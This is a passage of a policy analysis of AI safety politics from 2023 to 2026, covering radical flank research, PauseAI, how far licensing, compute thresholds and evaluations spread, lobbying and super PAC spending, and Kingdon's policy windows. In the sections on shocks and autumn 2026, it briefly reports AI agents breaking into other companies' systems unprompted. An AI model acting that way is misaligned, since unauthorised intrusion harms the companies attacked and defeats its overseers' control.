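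Haines examined the outside income of seven American civil rights organisations from 1957 to 1970. As part of the movement turned towards Black Power and riots broke out in the cities, moderate organisations received much more money, increasingly from foundations, companies and the federal government. Haines concluded that fear of the radicals had helped the moderates. However, other changes in American life during the 1960s may also have increased their income, and higher income does not show that they won new laws.

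Experiments can separate the effect of radicals on support for moderates from other influences. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg ran two, one about animal rights and the other about climate change, with 2,772 participants in total. In each, all participants read the same description of a moderate group, but the description of another group in the same movement varied. When the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, people saw the moderate group as less radical, identified with it more and supported it more. Giving the other group a radical agenda did not have this effect.

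Evidence on protest tactics is mixed, but most of it suggests that disruption does not reduce support for a cause. After Just Stop Oil blocked London's main ring road in November 2022, people who had become more aware of the group also supported the moderate Friends of the Earth more. Social Change Lab's *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss*, which used three YouGov surveys of about 2,000 people each, found that such protests had not cost the cause public support. In a randomised trial described in *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, reading an article about disruptive protest slightly raised the salience of the environment and support for green policies, but made people less likely to call themselves environmentalists. For animal rights, Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies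 affect attitudes towards animals* found that disruption could reduce support in the short term, though other research by the lab suggests that the backlash fades.

PauseAI combines a radical demand with peaceful, legal protest. If the results of Simpson and colleagues carry over to AI, its demand alone should do little to make moderate groups more popular. A smaller group, Stop AI, has blocked the doors of OpenAI's office in San Francisco, which is closer to the tactics that had an effect in their study. But few people have heard of Stop AI, so few can compare moderate groups with it.

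### Is asking for a pause bad politics?

Advocates of AI safety have argued since 2023 about whether radical demands help or hurt moderate ones. Those who favour asking for a pause say it widens the "Overton window", the range of policies that politicians consider respectable. Their favourite precedent is Extinction Rebellion, which demanded that Britain reach net zero carbon emissions by 2025. In June 2019, two months after the group's largest protests, Parliament legislated for net zero by 2050. But the government had asked its climate advisers about a net-zero target in October 2018, about two weeks before Extinction Rebellion's public launch. The protests therefore did not start the process, though they may have made the law easier to pass.

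They also argue that moderate demands achieve little, because technology companies fought even SB 1047, which required neither a pause nor licences. But California's next bill, the milder SB 53, became law.

Opponents of the slogan point to residents who block new housing, usually without campaigning against housing itself. These residents ask for planning rules, reviews and consultation, which each sound sensible but together can stop construction. On this view, campaigners should demand that AI companies prove a model safe before releasing it. Sceptics reply that builders are far weaker than AI companies and face no foreign rival. They also argue that movements against genetically modified crops and nuclear power succeeded while openly opposing the technology.

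Nobody can yet prove that a powerful model is safe, so demanding proof amounts to demanding a pause. The AI Policy Institute's figures suggest that framing it as a demand for proof wins much more support, since 82% agreed that developers should demonstrate control first and only 21% chose a ban over guardrails. But opponents will point out that the demand means a pause in practice, and voters may feel misled.

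The more serious charge is that calls for a pause discredit milder proposals. A lobbyist can describe a testing bill as the first step towards shutting the industry down, and a legislator who wants tests may then avoid the people best able to design them. This is plausible, but polls show no sign of it among voters. Between 2023 and 2026 the best-known demand grew from a six-month pause to an indefinite ban, while support for drug-style regulation went from 70% to 68%. The questions and samples differed, so the polls could have missed a modest effect in either direction. Legislators might also have changed their minds without voters doing so.

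There is some indirect evidence of a flank effect among executives. Amodei rejects a halt and presents pacing as the workable alternative, which is how a moderate would benefit from a radical's presence. But the reasons he gives for changing his mind might have persuaded him even if PauseAI had never existed.

It would be simple to test directly whether radical demands help or hurt moderate ones. Researchers could show half of a sample a campaign for a pause, show the other half nothing, and then ask everyone about compulsory testing. They could vary the campaigners' tactics as well as their demand. The study need not be expensive. Social Change Lab's funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, budgeted about $13,000 to recruit some 1,600 participants for a similar study of messages.

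## Why did some remedies spread while others stalled?

Public opinion does not explain which remedies became law. About two-thirds of American voters want new AI models to be reviewed as new drugs are, but no American law provides for this. Few voters can have an opinion on compute thresholds, yet every frontier AI law passed by the European Union or an American state contains one.

Six other explanations are plausible. A remedy may spread because it places little burden on AI companies, because it fits existing agencies and legal forms, or because it is vague enough for people who see the problem differently to agree on it. Rivalry with China may block remedies that would slow American companies. Organised funding and expert staff may help get a remedy adopted, and a shocking event may force politicians to act.

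### How far each remedy got

The table scores each remedy by the highest stage of uptake it had reached anywhere in the European Union, Britain or the United States. A score of 1 means public discussion, 2 voluntary commitment, 3 executive action, 4 statute and 5 enforced duty. The author assigned the scores.

| Remedy | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
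| Alignment research | 3 (American federal grants) | 3 | 3 (Britain's Alignment Project) | 3 |
| Licensing | 1 (Senate hearing and outline) | 1 | 1 | 1 (MONITOR Act introduced) |
| Compute threshold | 3 (Biden's executive order) | 4 (EU AI Act) | 4 (SB 53 signed) | 4 |
| Evaluations | 3 (Biden's order, first institutes) | 4 (EU AI Act) | 4 (EU duties begin) | 4 (Illinois audit law signed) |
| Pause or slowdown | 1 (open letter) | 1 | 1 | 2 (companies' own delays) |

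Some of these scores are debatable. Licensing would score 3 if the June 2026 export order against two Anthropic models counted as licensing, but the table excludes it because the government never published a rule that developers need approval. Anthropic's 2023 promise to stop training if its safeguards fell behind could also put the pause on rung 2 three years earlier, but the table lists such promises under evaluations because a test result triggers them. No remedy scores 5, since no authority has publicly fined a frontier developer or ordered a model off the market under these laws.

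Including China would change the table most. Since August 2023 Chinese developers have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering a chatbot to the public. This amounts to a licence, though officials mainly check for forbidden political content.

The ladder ranks remedies by their legal form, so a remedy can rank high and have little practical effect. For example, a compute threshold that requires a company to file a report ranks above £27 million of research grants.

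### What the companies could afford

If the burden on companies decides how far a remedy spreads, the least burdensome remedies should spread furthest. The best evidence for this is that remedies became less burdensome as they moved toward adoption. Legislators in California and New York dropped a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models before a governor would sign, and lobbying reportedly shortened the government's early access to new models under the June 2026 executive order.

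Alignment research and the European rules both fit the cost explanation badly. Alignment research is the cheapest of the five remedies for companies, yet it has stayed on rung 3 while thresholds and evaluations moved past it. Low cost removes opponents, but it does not give legislators a reason to write a law, and research grants seldom need one. The European rules passed even though they include large fines and a power to recall models.

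Licensing looks like the hardest case to explain, because OpenAI asked for it in 2023 even though it would have cost the company money. But OpenAI was only one company, and IBM opposed the idea at the same hearing. A company also risks little by requesting a rule that Congress is unlikely to pass.

### Agencies and legal forms

Officials can act faster when they already have the power, the staff and a model to copy. President Biden's 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president demand information from industry, so it did not need a new law. Britain and the United States could set up testing institutes inside existing departments. The June 2026 export order came from an office that already controlled exports.

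Compute thresholds spread even though experts disputed them, partly because they took a form that European law already used. The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 presumes that a technology company is a "gatekeeper" if it has enough users and turnover. The company may argue that it is an exception, and the Commission may designate others that fall below the thresholds. The AI Act treats models in almost the same way, with training compute in place of users. Its drafters needed a number that an official could check, and they could choose one without settling whether 10^25 operations are dangerous.

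If familiar legal forms spread more easily, licensing should have done well, because it is the most familiar of the five. Governments license banks, aircraft, medicines and reactors. But in 2023 the United States had no agency to issue AI licences, and creating one requires a law and funding from Congress. So an existing agency may matter more than a familiar form. That explanation is reasonable, but it was prompted by the failure of licensing, so the same failure can't also confirm it. The three bills now in Congress offer a new test, since all of them would put the regulator inside the Commerce Department.

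### Vague words and exact numbers

People who disagree about the danger can still sign the same text if it leaves enough out, as they did with the 2015 letter on research priorities, the one-sentence statement on extinction, the Bletchley Declaration and the employees' letter of July 2026. People can also agree on "evaluation" while meaning different things by it. A company can mean tests its own staff run before a launch, while a legislator can mean government inspectors with the power to block the launch.

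The compute threshold spread even though it is precise, and three state laws use the figure of 10^26 operations. People with different concerns can still support the same number. Those who fear large models accept the threshold because it covers those models, while those who worry about start-ups accept it because it exempts them.

Vagueness also seems to help a remedy only at the stage of declarations and open letters. It attracts signatures, but a court cannot enforce a text that does not say what anyone must do. Somebody has to make the text precise before it can become law, and then some of the signatories discover that they disagree. This may soon happen with pacing, which many executives endorsed in September, before anyone had written down how long a company should wait.

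### China

Rivalry with China was the most common argument against the 2023 pause, and Sam Altman turned against prior approval at a 2025 hearing about China. If rivalry determines which remedies spread, those that slow American companies should fail, and more decisively as Chinese models catch up.

The events of 2026 contradict the second half of this. The heads of American companies began to call for a slowdown when Chinese models were already close behind. They may have concluded that the danger had grown faster than the rivalry. But the first half still holds, because no law makes companies slow down, and President Trump, who would have to sign one, still refuses to accept global control of AI.

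In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models with codes of conduct, partly to protect young European companies from falling further behind American ones. They failed, and negotiators agreed on the 10^25 threshold the next month.

Rivalry with China has also helped one kind of control, limits on chip exports. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* points out that national security hawks and effective altruists tend to agree on these limits. (Effective altruists try to do the most good with their money and careers, and many of them treat AI risk as a high priority.) The hawks want to hold back the Chinese military, and the altruists also want governments to know where the chips are. Chinese companies have needed a licence for their chatbots since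 2023, which may weaken the objection that licensing would hand China the lead.

### Fellows and lobbyists

In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Politico complained that the network pushed officials to put an AI apocalypse at the top of the agenda, which might crowd out other worries and benefit AI companies with ties to the network. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the report for Fortune, described the influence as covert. The Horizon Institute, which places such fellows, started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner.

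A dozen people is not many, but Congress had very few experts of its own. Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, found that as late as October 2026 no member of the House appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI. In most offices, AI is one of several subjects a staffer covers. A fellow who understands the subject and costs the office nothing could therefore have considerable influence over what a member reads and whom they meet.

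The fellows had access, but their influence is harder to show. Congress passed no law on frontier AI in 2023, 2024 or 2025, which suggests they were less powerful than their critics feared. They may have affected the content of later bills more than their passage, but showing this would require finding clauses that would have read differently without them.

Companies have far more people in Washington. AI lobbying rose sharply in 2023, according to an OpenSecrets analysis published in Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*. By 2025, 3,570 federal lobbyists, 26% of all those registered, reported working on AI, according to Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reports that lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI work that year, and that Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most.

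The specialist AI companies started lobbying later, and their spending has grown quickly. POGO found in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $37 million between the start of 2024 and September 2026, roughly half of it in 2026. The three spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

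The campaign group Public Citizen, which counted the lobbyists, concludes in *Generative Influence* that the surge has "effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". The figures are too weak to support that conclusion. They include lobbyists who work on data centres and self-driving cars, and they show what a lobbyist worked on but not which side the client took. Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists AI safety standards and export controls among the issues the company lobbied on. Companies also lobby hardest when a law looks likely. Spending and serious bills both peaked in 2026, as one would expect if the bills prompted the spending.

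### The political committees

In 2025 the argument moved into elections. A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on a race if it does not coordinate with the candidate. The cryptocurrency industry had shown in 2024 how a single industry could use one, by threatening to spend tens of millions of dollars against candidates who favoured regulation and rewarding those who did not.

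Leading the Future copied this model in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among the biggest donors. A rival network, Public First, appeared months later and wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic has given millions to a non-profit linked to the network, on condition that it does not use the money for elections.

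The two networks had their main fight in June 2026, in the Democratic primary for a New York congressional seat. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. (Sledge's total for both is a little lower, at $21.3 million.) Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future saw Bores defeated despite spending less, but the winner also wants AI regulation. Within weeks, the governor of Illinois signed a law much like the RAISE Act.

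After that the industry's committees became cautious. A week before the November election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The largest exception was South Carolina, where groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Stan reports that AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million across 68 seats, and that Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

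Advocates of regulation had money of their own by then. Curi (2026) reports in *AI safety money floods into political races* that safety groups and individual donors, including employees of AI companies, had spent $48 million by mid-October. One donor, the investor Jacob Eliosoff, wanted to prevent a repeat of 2024, when politicians learned to keep quiet about cryptocurrency. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI.

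Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups, and argues that corporations tend to get the policies they pay for. But its total combines money from Anthropic and its opponents, who wanted different policies. The threat of spending did not keep candidates quiet either. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found that Democrats and their allies ran two advertisements mentioning Big Tech between 2020 and 2024, whereas candidates in 136 races used the theme in 2026. Tech Oversight campaigns against the big technology companies and welcomed this result, but the difference is too large to be explained by how it counted. Most of the advertisements were about data centres, the cost of living and corruption, not loss of control.

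The election results are poor evidence of whether spending affected the outcomes. Most Republicans whom either AI network backed in close races lost, in a year when Republicans lost nearly everywhere. Tomorrow Together, a committee that supports candidates who favour regulating AI and data centres, backed the winners in all six of its races, according to *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Most of those candidates might have won without the committee's spending.

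Licensing also fits this explanation poorly, because it stalled even though few proposals start with better connections. In 2023, OpenAI, Microsoft and the head of RAND supported it, and funded fellows were working in government.

### Did companies choose, or did advocates settle?

Critics of the industry think the companies accepted the remedies they could tolerate and blocked the others. In Amodei's account, advocates asked only for what seemed achievable. He writes in the June 2026 essay that before the risks were visible, it was hard to persuade most policymakers and companies to do anything but leave AI alone, so safety advocates pursued measures that would "preserve optionality" and prepare for a fast reaction later.

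If companies did the selecting, strong proposals should appear and then shrink as companies object, whereas if advocates held back, strong proposals should never appear. The first reading fits SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act, which both appeared and then shrank. The second fits licensing, since no senator turned the 2023 outline into a bill, and the most careful paper in favour of licensing advised against applying it to the models of the day.

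The influence of companies is also hard to separate from the choices of advocates, because advocates may hold back out of fear of the companies. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that power includes keeping an issue off the agenda, so that the powerful never have to win a vote on it. If an advocate drops licensing because the industry would defeat it, the industry has won, but no lobbying disclosure will show this. The distinction is even harder to draw for Anthropic, which is both an advocate and a company. It told legislators what was achievable, and it was one of the companies that weakened SB 1047.

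Which remedies seem politically achievable can change quickly. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed even the mild SB 53 in 2025. Two days after the 2026 election, it called on the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). The group may prefer one federal standard to several state ones, but it had also seen who won the election.

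### Shocks and windows

Shocking events best explain the timing of policy moves in 2026. The executive order on testing came less than two months after Claude Mythos Preview. *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* (Camden, 2026) reports that a bipartisan group in the House demanded immediate action after the break-in at Hugging Face. The White House Accord followed within the month.

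Yet most of the existing laws were passed without a shock. Negotiators agreed on the EU's threshold and California passed SB 53 before any AI system had done serious damage by itself. The summer of 2026 produced an accord, some delays and many bills, but no federal statute. A shock also doesn't determine which remedy politicians choose. Congress could have answered the same break-in with tests, licences, liability or a pause, and members have proposed all four.

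In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon drew on 247 interviews about health and transport policy in Washington to develop a theory of why some proposals advance while others stall. Kingdon described three largely separate streams. In the first, people come to see some condition as a problem. In the second, specialists develop policies, often for years before anyone asks for them. The third is politics, which includes elections, the national mood and changes of personnel. A proposal has its best chance when all three meet, which Kingdon called a policy window. Windows are short, and they close when the event that drew attention to the problem fades, when the people in office change, or when politicians feel that they have dealt with the problem. Having a workable proposal ready when a window opens is therefore a great advantage, because it is usually too late to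 start drafting one then.

Political opportunity theory comes from the study of protest. Peter Eisinger used the idea in 1973 to ask why some American cities had riots in the 1960s and others did not, and Doug McAdam and Sidney Tarrow later developed it. The theory holds that a movement's success depends heavily on outside conditions. A movement does better when institutions are open to it, when it has allies in them, and when the powerful are divided. The theory is about who has a chance to push an idea, while Kingdon's account is about when the idea can get through.

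| | Autumn 2023 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Experts warned of extinction, but no model had done much harm | AI agents had broken into other companies' systems unprompted |
| Policy | Reporting rules and thresholds were ready; licensing was an outline without tests | Drafted bills, and testers with three years of practice |
| Politics | A president willing to act by order; a divided Congress | A Democratic victory in Congress; a president who opposes new regulation |
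| Access | Senate forums, funded fellows, a sympathetic White House | A receptive new Congress, a hostile White House |
| Divisions among the powerful | Leading companies united against a pause | Executives backing rival political networks; a staff revolt at OpenAI |

In autumn 2023 the policy window was open for the White House and Europe, but barely for Congress. Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October, in a month when the House of Representatives had spent three weeks without a speaker. The European Union had been working on its AI Act since 2021, so the alarm over ChatGPT reached a bill already in its last negotiations. Both adopted measures that specialists had ready. Licensing had public attention and a famous sponsor, but nobody could say which tests a model would have to pass. On Kingdon's account, that is enough to explain why licensing failed, without any plot by the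 companies.

Kingdon's theory explains less about the pause, which was simple enough to draft in 2023. Political opportunity explains it better, since the leading companies all opposed a pause, both governments that mattered were against it, and PauseAI had no allies in office. William Gamson's study of 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945 found that groups that had organised in calm times did better when a crisis came. That fits the AI case, where Open Philanthropy and the research institutes had been working for years before ChatGPT, while PauseAI started during the excitement that followed. But PauseAI also had less money and made larger demands, so its late start may not be the reason it stalled.

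By autumn 2026, Amodei and Brockman had given money to rival political networks, and some of OpenAI's staff were in revolt against their managers. The Trump administration had begun to attack effective altruists for promoting AI "doom" (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). As a result, the people with the most developed proposals were the least welcome at the White House.

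Democrats then won control of Congress, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). Writing the morning after the election in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) thought they might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. With 56 senators, they would have to win over four Republicans to reach the 60 Senate votes that most bills need. Hashim expects a bill requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models to pass in the first few months of 2027, and thinks Trump might sign it. Overriding a veto would be much harder, because it takes two-thirds of both houses, which means about 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives.

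It is also unclear what voters wanted. Hiscott and Hendrycks cite a poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more people named corruption, the cost of living or the war with Iran. Voters were clearest on local questions, rejecting data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, by Stan's count. Hashim quotes a warning from Goldman Sachs that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. If that happened, neighbours' objections to noise and electricity bills might slow AI down more than any campaign for a pause has, without requiring agreement about the risk of extinction.

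A well-known weakness of political opportunity theory is that almost anything can count as an opportunity once a movement has succeeded. The split among the companies will look decisive if Congress passes a testing law in 2027, and the hostile White House will look decisive if it does not.

### Five cases and six explanations

With only five remedies to explain, at least one explanation was likely to look good by chance. Tossing a coin to predict whether each remedy would advance or stall would give at least four right answers about 19% of the time. With six such sets of predictions, the chance that at least one does that well is about 71%. The real explanations are better than coin tosses, but they also benefit from hindsight, because anyone testing them now already knows the results and can adjust them to fit.

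The five cases are also connected. Compute thresholds and evaluations reached rung 4 in the same European law, which uses the thresholds to determine who has to carry out evaluations. California took its threshold from a federal order, and New York and Illinois took theirs from California. Licensing returned in 2026 partly as a power to block models that fail an evaluation. Many of the same people and donors also worked on several remedies at once, so after a failure in one place they may have moved their effort to another.

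AI also changed over these years. The chatbots of 2023 could do little without a person typing, and by the summer of 2026 agents were breaking into companies on their own. Uptake may have risen because the danger became easier to see, in which case the committees, fellows and policy windows made less difference than they seem to have made. Comparing places in the same year partly controls for this. In 2025 Europeans and Americans used the same models, but only Europe had a law that required developers to test them. Something other than the technology must account for that difference. It could be the agencies, the companies or the lack of a European OpenAI, and a comparison of only two places can't show which.
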